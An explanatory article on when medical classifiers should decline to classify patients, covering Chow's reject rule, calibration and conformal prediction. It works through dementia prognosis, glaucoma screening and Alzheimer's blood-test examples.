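# When a medical classifier should decline to answer: reliability, unclassified patients and the prediction of dementia

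## What it means for a medical classifier to decline

A medical classifier is a computer program that uses data about patients to sort them into classes, such as "has the disease" and "does not have the disease". Most classifiers give every patient a class, however weak the evidence, which is called forced prediction. A classifier can also be designed to assign no class to the patients it would be most likely to get wrong, which is called abstention. Researchers have studied this option for decades under names such as the reject option and selective prediction, and Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, traces it to work by Chow in 1957.

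### From patient data to a label

A medical classifier first turns a patient's data into a score, often a probability, and then compares the score with a cut-off to assign a class. Korolev, Symonds and Bozoki (2016), in *Predicting Progression from Mild Cognitive Impairment to Alzheimer's Dementia*, built a typical example from the records of 259 people who had memory problems but no dementia. They started with more than 750 candidate measurements, including cognitive test scores, brain measurements from MRI scans and levels of blood proteins. Their best model typically used about ten of these to estimate each person's probability of developing Alzheimer's dementia within three years. A probability above 50% puts the person in the "will progress" class.

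The second step discards information. A person at 51% gets the same label as a person at 97%, while people at 49% and 51% get opposite labels even though the model gives them nearly the same probability. A doctor who sees only the label cannot tell which patients were close to 50%.

One remedy is to report a probability instead of a label. For example, the model in *Revising the ABIDE MCI to dementia prediction model*, by van der Veere, van Harten and colleagues, estimates how a patient's risk of dementia grows over time. But a doctor still has to decide whether to prescribe a drug, and researchers running a clinical trial have to decide whether to enrol the patient. Whoever decides applies a cut-off, even if the software doesn't.

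### Mild cognitive impairment

Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is measurable cognitive decline that leaves daily life largely intact. Some people with MCI go on to develop dementia. Those who do so during a study's follow-up period are called progressors, and the rest are called stable.

The 120 "stable" people in the study by Korolev and colleagues included 13 who had returned to normal cognition. Recovery can be much more common outside clinics. In the Japanese town of Hisayama, 31.3% of older residents with MCI had normal cognition five years later, according to *Short-term and long-term reversion rates to normal cognition*.

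How many people progress from mild cognitive impairment (MCI) to dementia depends on where researchers look and for how long. Mitchell and Shiri-Feshki pooled 41 cohorts in *Rate of progression of mild cognitive impairment to dementia* (2009) and found that 9.6% of people with MCI developed dementia each year in specialist clinics, against 4.9% in the community. They concluded that most people with MCI do not progress even after ten years. *Mild cognitive impairment-to-Alzheimer's dementia progression risk* (Lombardo, Caraglia and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer analysis of 66 clinic-based studies that puts the yearly rate at 10.9%. The rate was 13.1% in studies that followed people for three years and 7.8% in those that went past five. Lombardo and colleagues' own INTERCEPTOR project followed 351 people from Italian memory clinics for up to three years, and 104 of them (29.6%) developed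 dementia.

Who counts as a progressor also depends on the length of follow-up. Van der Veere and colleagues looked separately at people with abnormal levels of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. For the lowest-risk people in this group, the model's predicted median time to dementia was 7.4 years. In a three-year study, most of them would count as stable, and a prediction of "stable" would be scored as correct.

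### Why a prognosis matters, and what a wrong one costs

In an online survey, Vermeulen, Roudijk and colleagues (2024), in *Prognostic Information on Progression to Dementia*, asked Dutch people aged 60 to 75 to imagine having MCI. Of the respondents, 55.5% wanted a prediction of whether they would develop dementia and 24.2% did not. Those who wanted one often mentioned making arrangements with family, planning their care and having more certainty about the future. Patients interviewed for *Exploring the views of key stakeholders on dementia risk prediction* also talked about putting their finances and care in order, though one called the knowledge "a double-edged sword".

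Researchers also want a prognosis, because they learn little about whether a drug delays dementia from trial participants who would have stayed stable without it. Prognosis matters more now that lecanemab and donanemab, two antibody drugs that target amyloid, are licensed for the early stage of Alzheimer's disease, which includes MCI. Patients receive these drugs by infusion every two to four weeks and need regular brain scans in the first year, because the drugs can cause swelling and small bleeds in the brain.

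A wrong prediction of dementia can lead to unnecessary treatment. Rossini and Pappalettera (2026), in *Should all MCI with Alzheimer's biological diagnosis receive anti-amyloid therapy?*, point out that a treated person who would never have progressed gets no benefit and still bears the risks, burdens and costs. The prediction can also cause harm without treatment. Vermeulen and colleagues asked members of the public to imagine living with MCI and value that life on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). A high predicted risk lowered the value by 0.18 compared with no prediction, while a low predicted risk raised it by only 0.06. Because the participants were imagining the situation, these figures are a rough guide to what patients would feel.

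A wrong prediction of "stable" causes harm more slowly. The person loses time to plan and may miss the period in which a drug for early disease could have helped. The benefit lost by missing the drug is uncertain, since trials have shown only a modest slowing of decline over 18 months.

Researchers have built many models to make this prediction. *Limited generalizability and high risk of bias in multivariable models* (2025), a systematic review, covers 62 studies, 41 of them on machine learning models. As its title suggests, the models' quality is a problem. Vermeulen and colleagues noted in 2024 that clinics generally gave people with MCI no individual prognosis.

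### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

The share of correct predictions is a poor measure when one outcome is much more common than the other. In INTERCEPTOR, 85 of the 351 people developed Alzheimer's dementia, the outcome its model predicts. The 19 who developed other dementias counted as non-cases. A program that labelled everybody "no Alzheimer's dementia" would be right for 266 people, or 76%, but would miss all 85 cases. The INTERCEPTOR model was right 82% of the time at its high-risk cut-off, and its advantage over such a program is clearer when the errors are split by type.

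Sensitivity is the share of progressors whom the model labels as progressors, and specificity is the share of stable people whom it labels as stable. A useless program that labels everyone as stable has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100%. Lombardo and colleagues set their high-risk cut-off at a predicted risk of 44%, which gave a sensitivity of 64.2% and a specificity of 88.0%. So the model missed about 36 of every 100 people who went on to Alzheimer's dementia, and raised a false alarm for 12 of every 100 who did not. A lower cut-off would catch more progressors but raise more false alarms among stable people.

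The meaning of "accuracy" varies between papers. Korolev and colleagues report 80% for their best model, but this is the average of its sensitivity (83.4%) and specificity (76.4%), which gives both groups equal weight regardless of size.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance over all possible cut-offs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen progressor has a higher score than a randomly chosen stable person. A coin toss gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model by Korolev and colleagues reached 0.87, which is a good ranking, but an AUC does not identify the patients whose labels are likely to be wrong.

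### Abstention, coverage and selective risk

To abstain, a classifier needs a number that measures doubt about its prediction. In Rabanser's general form of the rule, f(x) is the class the model would assign to patient x, and g(x) is the doubt about that class. The model outputs f(x) if g(x) is at or below a threshold τ, and otherwise outputs ⊥, the symbol for "no class".

One measure of doubt is how close the probability is to 50%. Korolev and colleagues tried a rule of this kind, classifying a person only if the probability of progression was at least 70% or at most 30%. They called everyone in between, about 27% of the group, "ambiguous". Other methods use different measures, such as credibility, which is low when a patient resembles none of the earlier cases. The right threshold depends on how harmful an error is compared with no answer.

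Two numbers describe the result:

- Coverage is the share of patients to whom the model assigns a class.
- Selective risk is the error rate among those patients.

A model that has to classify all 100 patients in a group might misclassify 20 of them. If the same model can leave the 30 most doubtful patients unclassified, and it would have misclassified 12 of those, 8 errors remain among the other 70.

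| | Forced prediction | 30 patients unclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given a class | 100 | 70 |
| Correct predictions | 80 | 62 |
| Wrong predictions | 20 | 8 |
| Coverage | 100% | 70% |
| Error rate among those given a class | 20% | 11% |

When the model declines to classify some patients, doctors can rely more on the classes it does give, but the model is no better at predicting dementia. If it had to classify the 30 patients it declined, it would still be wrong about 12 of them, an error rate of 40%. The other 18 lose a correct prediction, and nobody can tell them apart from the 12 in advance.

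The gain also depends on the errors being concentrated among the patients the classifier is least sure about. If the 20 errors had been spread evenly over all 100 patients, setting 30 patients aside would have removed six errors and left 14 among the other 70. The error rate would still have been 20%, and 30 people would have gone without an answer for no benefit. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, make this point about software that reads cervical smears and refers uncertain ones to a specialist. Two models with the same accuracy can behave very differently once they are allowed to refer cases, because one makes its mistakes at low confidence and the other makes them at any level of confidence.

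Sensitivity and specificity also need care when a classifier can abstain, because they usually include only the patients it classified. If the classifier abstains on a patient who later develops dementia, that patient is excluded from the calculation and does not count as missed.

"Coverage" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. A conformal predictor tests each possible class for a new patient by comparing the patient with earlier patients whose class is known. It can return a set of classes instead of a single one, with a guarantee that the set misses the true class no more often than a chosen error level. This guarantee is commonly called "coverage" in papers on these methods, but is called validity here. Rabanser's background chapter uses "coverage" in both senses within a few pages. A method that answers "progressor or stable" for every patient is never wrong, so its coverage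 in the conformal sense is 100%, but its coverage in the sense of the table above is zero because it gives no patient a single class.

### What abstention is not

A patient can lack a prediction because data are missing rather than because the classifier is in doubt. Some INTERCEPTOR participants had missing results because a laboratory sample was lost or inadequate, or because an MRI scan failed to upload. Korolev and colleagues excluded 30 of 289 eligible people, about 10%, for incomplete data before training, and the "ambiguous" patients were 27% of the remaining 259. In total, roughly 100 of the 289, about 35%, would have had no usable answer. A hospital planning to use such a model would want both the total and its two parts, since better record-keeping helps only with incomplete data.

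A classifier can make a prediction even when some of a patient's data are missing. In the cohorts that van der Veere and colleagues pooled, more than a third of people had no usable measurements from spinal fluid. The researchers estimated the missing values statistically and kept those people in. So a classifier may make a prediction for a patient with an incomplete record and decline to make one for a patient whose record is complete.

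Some brain scans in INTERCEPTOR had artifacts that made them hard to interpret, and it often makes sense to repeat such a scan. Abstention is instead for readable scans whose evidence is ambiguous, where a second scan may well look the same. Rabanser notes that the most common doubt score, the probability of the top class, can be overconfident on unrecognisable inputs, so a separate quality check is a safer way to catch bad images.

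*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), on language models that help with diagnosis, makes a similar distinction by letting the model either ask for the missing evidence or defer. Deferral means passing the patient to a named next step, such as a clinician or another test, whereas abstention alone only withholds the class.

The most dangerous mistake is to confuse a declined answer with a low-risk result, which is a prediction. In INTERCEPTOR, low risk means a risk below 22% over three years, whereas the people Korolev and colleagues called ambiguous had predicted risks between 30% and 70%. A doctor who took "no class" to mean "nothing to worry about" would be reassuring people, many of whom will develop dementia.

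Abstention is harder to distinguish from a medium-risk result. INTERCEPTOR has a medium group, from 22% to just under 44%, and Korolev and colleagues could have given their ambiguous group the same name. But "medium risk" is a prediction that follow-up can show to be wrong, as it would if 80% of the medium group developed dementia. No later diagnosis can contradict an abstention, because it includes no prediction about the patient.

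## When declining costs less than guessing

In the example of 100 patients, leaving the 30 most doubtful ones unclassified avoided 12 errors. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful no answer is compared with an error. If an error counts as 1 unit of harm and no answer counts as d, leaving the 30 patients unclassified causes 30d units of harm and prevents 12, so it is worthwhile when d is below 0.4. Making the same comparison for each patient gives a rule for when to decline.

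### Chow's rule

The rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading worn or smudged print as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer assigns a cost to each possible outcome in advance, and the machine takes the action with the lowest expected cost, which may be declining to read the character.

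Suppose a model gives each class a probability, and the highest of these is m. If the model names that class, it will be wrong with probability 1 − m. With an error cost of 1, the expected cost of predicting is therefore also 1 − m. Declining costs d whatever the truth turns out to be. So the model should decline when 1 − m is greater than d, which is the same as:

decline when m < 1 − d

If declining is a fifth as bad as an error (d = 0.2), the model should decline whenever its highest class probability is below 80%. With only two classes, the highest probability is always at least 50%, so the model should never decline once d reaches 0.5.

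Chow's rule can also be used in reverse, to work out d from the cut-offs. The cut-offs of 30% and 70% that Korolev and colleagues tried correspond to d = 0.3, so anyone who adopts them is treating three unclassified patients as slightly less bad than one wrong prediction.

Chow returned to the subject in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which shows that the error rate can be calculated from the reject rate. The reasoning is short. Let R be the share of patients declined and E the share of all patients who get a wrong prediction. If d rises slightly, the model starts to classify a few more patients, and these are the ones whose best class has a probability of almost exactly 1 − d. Each of them has a chance d of being misclassified. A small change in R therefore changes E by −d times as much:

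dE = −d · dR

For example, if a clinic at d = 0.3 classifies five more patients out of every 100, it should expect about 1.5 more errors. Adding up these small steps from d = 0 gives the whole error rate using only the model's own probabilities. A hospital could therefore estimate its error rate without waiting three years to see who develops dementia, but only if those probabilities are correct.

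### Two kinds of error, two cut-offs

Chow's simple rule treats all errors alike, but missing a progressor and raising a false alarm do different harm. Suppose the harm is 10 for a missed progressor, 2 for a false alarm and 0.5 for no answer. These numbers are illustrative, and only their ratios matter, since doubling all three would not change any decision.

For a patient whose probability of progression is p, the three options have these expected costs:

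- Predicting "stable" costs 10p, because the prediction is wrong with probability p.
- Predicting "will progress" costs 2(1 − p).
- Declining costs 0.5.

Answering "stable" has a lower expected loss than declining when 10p is below 0.5, or p is below 0.05. Answering "will progress" does when 2(1 − p) is below 0.5, or p is above 0.75. The model should decline when p is between 0.05 and 0.75.

| Probability of progression | Cost of "stable" | Cost of "will progress" | Cost of no answer | Cheapest option |
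|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.30 | 1.94 | 0.50 | "Stable" |
| 10% | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.50 | No answer |
| 40% | 4.00 | 1.20 | 0.50 | No answer |
| 80% | 8.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | "Will progress" |

The classifier makes a prediction for the patient at 80%, with a one in five chance of being wrong, but declines to answer for the patient at 10%, for whom "stable" would be right nine times out of ten. A single threshold on the highest probability could not produce this result, because any threshold low enough to classify the patient at 80% would also classify the patient at 10%.

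In general, if a missed progressor costs M, a false alarm costs F and no answer costs N, the lower cut-off is N/M and the upper one is 1 − N/F. Raising N brings them closer together:

| Cost of no answer | Predict "stable" up to | Predict "will progress" from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 1.67 or more | 0.17 | 0.17 |

In the last row, the option to decline disappears. A model that has to classify everybody should switch from "stable" to "will progress" where the two predictions have the same expected cost, at p = 1/6, or about 17%. That cost is about 1.67. At any other probability, one of the predictions has a lower expected cost, so 1.67 is the maximum for a well-chosen guess. If declining costs more than this, guessing is always better. The general formula for this limit is MF/(M + F).

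The case for declining therefore depends heavily on N. Raising N from 0.5 to 1 shrinks the range of probabilities for which the classifier declines to answer from 70 percentage points to 40, and raising it to a little more than triple its initial value of 0.5 removes the range.

### Why the probabilities have to be right

Chow's rule assumes that the true probabilities are known, but a real model can only estimate them. The usual approach is to put the estimates into the formula as if they were true. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* calls this the plug-in rule.

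This requires calibration, meaning that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 3% probability of progression when 12% of them progress. With the costs above, the model predicts "stable", and the expected cost, based on its prediction, is 0.3 per patient. The real cost is 1.2, more than twice the cost of declining. A model can make this mistake and still have an excellent AUC, because it may rank the patients correctly.

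Naive Bayes, a simple and popular classifier, tends to make this mistake. It starts from the odds of progression in the whole group and multiplies them by one factor for each measurement, as if every measurement were independent evidence. Suppose that 30% of a group progress and that a poor score on a memory test triples the odds. A patient with a poor score goes from odds of 30:70 to 90:70, a probability of 56%. If the patient scores poorly on five memory tests that all measure nearly the same thing, the last four add almost no information, but naive Bayes triples the odds each time and ends up at 99%. If a good score divides the odds by three, a patient who does well on all five gets a probability of 0.2%, when the correct figure is about 12.5%.

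With cut-offs at 0.05 and 0.75, neither patient should get a prediction, but naive Bayes gives one to both. Overlapping measurements push most of its probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the model almost never declines. Dementia data are prone to this problem because memory clinics often use several tests of the same ability.

Two standard methods can correct a trained model's probabilities. Both need a set of patients with known outcomes who were not in the training data.

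Platt scaling, named after the computer scientist John Platt, fits an S-shaped curve that converts the model's score s into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

The values of a and b are chosen to make the curve fit the observed outcomes as well as possible. For naive Bayes, the logarithm of the odds is a sensible score. In the example with five memory tests, the model has counted the same evidence five times. Setting a = 0.2 and b = −0.68 corrects this exactly, changing 99% to 56% and 0.2% to 12.5%, but real distortions are rarely so regular.

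Isotonic regression doesn't assume any particular curve, only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. It sorts the patients by score and averages neighbours whose outcomes are in the wrong order. Suppose five groups of 20 patients, from the lowest scores to the highest, contain 1, 5, 3, 12 and 16 progressors. The rates are 5%, 25%, 15%, 60% and 80%. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method merges them into one group of 40 with a rate of 20%. (The real procedure starts from individual patients instead of groups.)

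Isotonic regression can correct distortions that Platt scaling can't, but it needs more data and may fit chance patterns in a small sample. Korolev and colleagues and INTERCEPTOR each had only a few hundred people, and setting some aside for calibration leaves fewer for training. With samples this small, Platt scaling is often safer because it fits only two numbers.

Neither method makes a model better at distinguishing patients who progress from those who remain stable. A model that gave every patient a probability of 30% would be perfectly calibrated in a group where 30% progress, but with the cut-offs above it would leave every patient unclassified.

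*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and rejections when the probability estimates contain errors, as they may even after repair. It proposes a separate threshold for each class. The test case was the classification of remote-sensing images. Separate thresholds can therefore be useful even when all errors are equally serious.

A repaired model may also become miscalibrated again at another hospital. Akhtar and Tanveer point out in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) that confidence learned on one group of patients can stay high after the equipment or the mix of patients changes. When this happens, the model makes more errors without declining more often.

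### A glaucoma network that declines more than half the time

*Two Machine Learning Models to Economize Glaucoma Screening Programs* (Hitzl, Lenzhofer and colleagues, 2025) used two cut-offs to decide who could skip screening. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, usually without symptoms until late, so people have to be screened for it, but most of those screened never develop it. The researchers wanted to identify, at their first examination, people who would stay healthy for ten years.

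The researchers used data from a long-running programme in Salzburg, Austria, that had screened 6,889 people and re-examined 976 of them about ten years later. They used one eye from each of the 585 people with complete data. Their main neural network used age, eye pressure, optic nerve measurements and the presence of flaky deposits in the eye (pseudoexfoliation) to predict whether the eye would stay free of open-angle glaucoma without needing pressure-lowering treatment. Over ten years, 41 of the 585 eyes (7%) developed glaucoma or needed treatment.

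Without the option to decline, the network was of little use. Of the eyes it predicted would stay healthy, 93.5% did, but predicting that every eye would stay healthy would have been right 93% of the time.

The researchers then chose two cut-offs on the network's probability, aiming above all to avoid telling someone who would develop glaucoma that they were safe. The network declined to classify 332 eyes (57%) and correctly predicted that the other 253 would stay healthy. Among 253 eyes picked at random, about 18 would have developed glaucoma or needed treatment. A simpler logistic regression model also made no false "healthy" predictions but left more eyes unclassified (69%).

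A second network predicted only whether glaucoma would develop, whether or not the eye was treated. It classified 271 eyes, or 46%, and was again right every time. (The paper's abstract swaps the shares of classified and unclassified eyes for this network.)

Hitzl and colleagues conclude that 43% of eyes can "safely be excluded" from screening for up to ten years. Their result of 253 out of 253 is weaker evidence than it appears, because it combines the eyes used to train the network with those used to test it. The test set had only 117 eyes. If the network also classified 43% of those, it made about 50 predictions on eyes that weren't used in training. Even with no errors in 50 predictions, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%, which is close to the 7% expected with no model. The researchers plan to test the network at other eye clinics, which would be sensible to do before anyone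 goes ten years without screening.

The study is still a good example of a case where declining to answer does little harm. An unclassified person stays in the screening programme and sees a specialist, as would have happened without the network. A wrong "healthy" prediction could lead to someone losing their sight. Because a wrong prediction can do so much more harm than declining, Chow's rule would also leave many people unclassified. All 41 eyes that developed glaucoma or needed treatment were in the unclassified group, along with 291 that stayed healthy.

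### Blood tests for Alzheimer's disease

Some of the new blood tests for Alzheimer's disease also use two cut-offs. They measure p-tau217, a form of the protein tau whose level in the blood rises as amyloid builds up in the brain. The tests detect amyloid present at the time of testing. Amyloid makes a person with MCI more likely to develop dementia, but the tests do not predict whether that person will.

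The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the first of these tests, Fujirebio's Lumipulse, in May 2025. The test divides the level of p-tau217 by the level of one form of amyloid in the same blood sample. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* contains the cut-offs and results from 499 people with cognitive symptoms or complaints. A brain scan (amyloid PET) or a spinal fluid test had shown which of them had amyloid.

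| Result | Ratio | People | Had amyloid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.00370 or less | 182 | 5 (2.7%) |
| Indeterminate | 0.00371 to 0.00737 | 98 | 49 (50.0%) |
| Positive | 0.00738 or more | 219 | 201 (91.8%) |

The test was indeterminate for 19.6% of people. It was wrong about 23 of the other 401, or 5.7%. Counting all the indeterminate results as positive, or all as negative, would have added 49 errors and raised the error rate to 14.4%. The indeterminate range is a good place to decline because exactly half of the people in it had amyloid, close to the 51% in the whole group, so doctors learned almost nothing new from an indeterminate result.

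Fujirebio had chosen the cut-offs using 208 other blood samples, of which 20.2% were indeterminate. The share was almost the same in the 499 new people, which is stronger evidence than the glaucoma study could provide. But the share depends on who takes the test. It was 15.6% among the 154 people with MCI and 32.7% among 49 people who had noticed a decline in their own memory or thinking but did not have MCI.

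An earlier Fujirebio test, which uses spinal fluid, also has a middle range, but a result there counts as "likely positive", which is a prediction rather than an abstention like the blood test's "indeterminate". FDA also distinguishes an indeterminate result from a failed measurement, where the laboratory can't calculate the ratio and should test the sample again.

FDA advises that people with an indeterminate result "should be considered for further testing" but does not name a test. The obvious candidates are PET scans and spinal fluid tests, which served as the standard in the study. *FDA Clears Two New Blood Tests to Detect Alzheimer’s in Adults* (Psychiatric News, 2026) notes that PET scans are expensive and spinal fluid tests are invasive. Blood tests are meant largely to avoid these procedures, but about one person in five may still need a scan or a spinal fluid test.

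In December 2025 Fujirebio told laboratories to stop using certain batches of the Lumipulse test because some ratios were coming out too high. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Lumipulse G pTau217/BAmyloid 142 Plasma Ratio* (2026), this could put people without amyloid into the positive range or send them for unnecessary further tests. The recall was still open in July 2026, with the cause under investigation. The problem resembles a calibration problem in a classifier, because the cut-offs stayed the same while the meaning of the ratios changed. A sudden rise in the share of indeterminate results can be an early sign of this, so laboratories have a reason to track it.

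By September 2026 the FDA had cleared four blood tests for Alzheimer's disease, according to Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026). The second, cleared in October 2025, was Roche and Eli Lilly's Elecsys test for a related protein, p-tau181. Two more were cleared within a week of each other in August 2026. C2N Diagnostics' PrecivityAD2 is for adults aged 40 and older with cognitive symptoms, according to Thompson's *FDA approves first Alzheimer's blood test for Americans as young as 40* (2026). The other, an Elecsys test for p-tau217, is for people aged 55 and older with cognitive decline. The Alzheimer’s Association (2026) says doctors can use the p-tau217 test to confirm or rule out amyloid in primary and specialist care.

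Unclear results are harder to follow up as testing moves into primary care. The FDA cleared the Lumipulse test for specialist settings, where a PET scan or spinal fluid test may be available in the same hospital. A family doctor would usually have to refer the patient and wait.

### Who can set the cost of "no answer"

The cost of an error depends mostly on the disease and its treatment. The cost of giving no answer depends on what happens to the patient next, which a model's developers often don't know. Chow took the costs as given. Akhtar and Tanveer also include a cost for deferral in their formula, and write that such costs "express clinical preference and are specified outside the algorithm", so somebody still has to choose them.

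One way to estimate the cost of declining is to add the cost of the next step to the expected cost of the errors that remain after it. Take the patient with a 40% probability of progression, for whom the better guess, "will progress", costs 1.2. Suppose a further test costs 0.3 in money, delay and discomfort, and halves the expected cost of error to 0.6. Declining then costs 0.9, so it is worthwhile. For a patient at 90%, the guess costs only 0.2, less than the test alone, so the model should predict.

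If there is no further test, and the patient goes to a doctor who has the same information as the model and has to make the same guess, the guess still costs at least 1.2 and the appointment adds to it. By this calculation, declining isn't worthwhile for any patient, because it only moves the guess to someone else. It is worthwhile when the next step adds new information, such as a scan, a specialist's judgement or another year of observation. It can also be worthwhile when the doctor doesn't need to guess and can choose a course that is reasonable either way, such as a check-up in six months.

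This is harder to arrange for dementia prognosis than in the other two examples. An unclassified eye goes back to a specialist, and an indeterminate blood test can lead to a PET scan that shows whether amyloid is present. But no scan can determine whether a person with MCI will develop dementia within three years, so often the only way to find out is to wait. Waiting probably does more harm now that there are drugs for the early stage of Alzheimer's disease.

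The harm of declining to answer also differs between patients. About a quarter of the people whom Vermeulen and colleagues surveyed would not want a prediction, so getting no answer might not harm them at all. Someone who has to decide this year whether to sell a house might prefer a doubtful prediction to none. A manufacturer that builds fixed cut-offs into a test has to choose one compromise for all patients.

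The clinic is therefore better placed than the developer to set the cost of declining, ideally after asking patients, because it knows its waiting times and what it can offer next. The developer can supply calibrated probabilities and show how many patients would go unclassified at several costs, instead of fixing one pair of cut-offs.

Some clinics may find it easier to start from their capacity. If a clinic can offer extra tests to 15 of every 100 patients, a rule that declines 40 will create a queue, which raises the cost of declining. Chow's 1957 paper includes a version of the problem that fits this case, which fixes the share of cases to decline and minimizes the error rate among the rest. With equal error costs, that means declining the 15 patients whose highest class probability is lowest. With unequal costs, it means declining the 15 for whom the better guess has the highest expected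 cost. The clinic doesn't have to state a cost for declining, but its choice implies one, equal to the lowest expected cost of guessing among the patients it declines.

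## Credibility and confidence, and how a threshold sets the unclassified share

Chow's rule gives good decisions only if the model's probabilities are right. Conformal prediction requires less of the model. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) traces the method to Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group in the 1990s. The method compares a new patient with earlier patients whose outcomes are known, and measures how unusual the new patient would be as a member of each class. Its error rate stays below a chosen limit even if the model is badly calibrated, as long as new patients come from the same population as the earlier ones. But "error" has a special meaning here, and the limit does not apply to selective risk.

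### One patient among 20

Conformal prediction starts with a nonconformity score, a number that is high when a patient fits a class badly. Almost any model can supply this score. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the class. If a model gives a woman with MCI an 80% probability of progressing to dementia, her score is 0.2 for "will progress" and 0.8 for "stable".

Suppose a clinic also knows the outcomes of 19 earlier patients whose data played no part in training the model. Each of them has one score, for the class that turned out to be true. In order, the scores are:

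0.08, 0.12, 0.17, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.29, 0.31, 0.33, 0.36, 0.38, 0.41, 0.44, 0.47, 0.52, 0.58, 0.63, 0.71, 0.86

The next step is to try each class on the new patient in turn:

- As a member of "will progress", she has a score of 0.2. Sixteen earlier patients have a score at least that high. Counting her as well makes 17 out of 20, so the p-value is 0.85.
- As a member of "stable", she has a score of 0.8. Only one earlier patient has a score at least that high. Counting her makes 2 out of 20, so the p-value is 0.10.

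For n earlier patients, the general formula for a conformal p-value is:

p = (number of patients, the new one included, whose score is at least as high as the new patient's) / (n + 1)

A high p-value means the patient would be a typical member of the class, and a low p-value means she would be an unusual one. The p-values for the different classes don't have to add up to 1, and hers add up to 0.95.

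The prediction set contains every class whose p-value is above a chosen error level:

| Error level | Prediction set |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | "Will progress" and "stable" |
| 0.10 | "Will progress" |
| 0.90 | Empty |

At an error level of 0.05, the evidence is too weak to rule out "stable". At 0.10 it is just strong enough, because a class stays in the set only if its p-value exceeds the error level. At 0.90 the class with the higher p-value also drops out, leaving the set empty.

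*Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2008) summarizes all the possible sets with two numbers. Credibility is the largest p-value, here 0.85, which is the error level at which the set becomes empty. Confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value, here 0.90. Papers often replace the error level with a "confidence level", which is one minus the error level. In those terms, this patient gets a single class at any confidence level above 15% and up to 90%.

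### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee assumes that the new patient and the earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect the joint probability of their data. This holds if all 20 patients are drawn at random from the same population, but it can fail if, for example, the new patient comes from a different hospital.

Under this assumption, and with the true class filled in, the new patient's score is one of 20 scores in random order, so it is equally likely to have any rank. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the theory, builds the method on this fact. The p-value of the true class is therefore equally likely to be 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and so on up to 1. At an error level of 0.10, the set misses the true class only if that p-value is 0.05 or 0.10. The chance of this is 2 in 20, or 10%, which equals the chosen level.

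If several patients have the same score, p-values tend to be higher and the sets miss the true class less often than the error level allows. Gammerman and Vovk show that breaking ties at random makes the error rate exact.

This argument holds for any score, so even random numbers would give valid sets. A good score excludes the wrong class more often. At an error level of 0.10, sets based on random numbers would include the true class 90% of the time, but they would also include the wrong class 90% of the time, so most patients would get both.

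The number of earlier patients also limits how small a p-value can be. With 19, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 20, or 0.05, so at an error level of 0.01 every patient would get both classes, however clear the case. The method needs at least 99 earlier patients to rule out a class at that level.

The guarantee differs from selective risk in that a set containing both classes always counts as correct. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, classified iris flowers into two species by sepal length. They drew 1,000 random samples of 25 flowers and used 24 flowers from each sample to classify the last one at an error level of 0.08. They tried three nonconformity scores, based on the most similar flowers (nearest neighbour), the average of each species, and a line separating the two species (a support-vector machine).

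| | Nearest neighbour | Species average | Support-vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both species | 795 | 477 | 762 |
| Empty | 9 | 49 | 1 |
| One species, right | 164 | 441 | 195 |
| One species, wrong | 32 | 33 | 42 |
| Sets that missed the true species | 4.1% | 8.2% | 4.3% |
| Error rate among single answers | 16% | 7% | 18% |

With the nearest-neighbour score, 4.1% of the sets missed the true species, about half the 8% that the error level allowed. But the method named a single species for only 196 flowers, and 16% of those answers were wrong. The overall error rate was lower because another 795 sets named both species and so could not miss the true one. A doctor who took "92% confidence" to mean that 92% of the single-class answers are right would expect half as many errors as there were.

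### Transductive, split and class-conditional versions

The original, transductive version of the method adds the new patient to the earlier ones, assigning each possible class in turn, and recalculates all the scores each time. With two classes, this usually means training the model twice for every new patient. Researchers with small samples sometimes choose this version because it makes full use of the data.

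The example of 20 patients uses the split version, also called inductive. It trains the model on one group of patients and takes the scores for comparison from a separate group, the calibration set. The model needs training only once, but it can't learn from the calibration patients, so the prediction sets may be larger.

Both versions limit the error rate over all patients, so the rarer class can still have a high error rate. Suppose 30% of patients progress and the error level is 0.10. The sets could miss the true class for 2% of stable patients and about 29% of those who progress, and the overall error rate would still be 10%.

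The class-conditional version, also called a Mondrian predictor, prevents this by comparing the new patient only with earlier members of the class it is testing. The p-value for "will progress" becomes the share of progressors, counting the new patient as one, whose score is at least as high as hers. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) explains that this controls the equivalents of the false positive and false negative rates separately. *Conformal Predictors for Compound Activity Prediction* (2016) combines the class-conditional version with the split version to handle large data sets in which one class is rare.

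Bi, Sun and colleagues (2026) had good reason to use class-specific cut-offs in *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records*. Of the 3,434 people in their Canadian data, 2,853 had Parkinson's disease, 410 were healthy and only 171 had one of the rarer conditions that resemble Parkinson's. When their model had to name one category, it was right 89% of the time overall, but for only 10% of the people with rarer conditions. The prediction sets included the right category for 98% of those people. The sets contained 1.85 of the three categories on average, so much of this improvement came from naming more categories.

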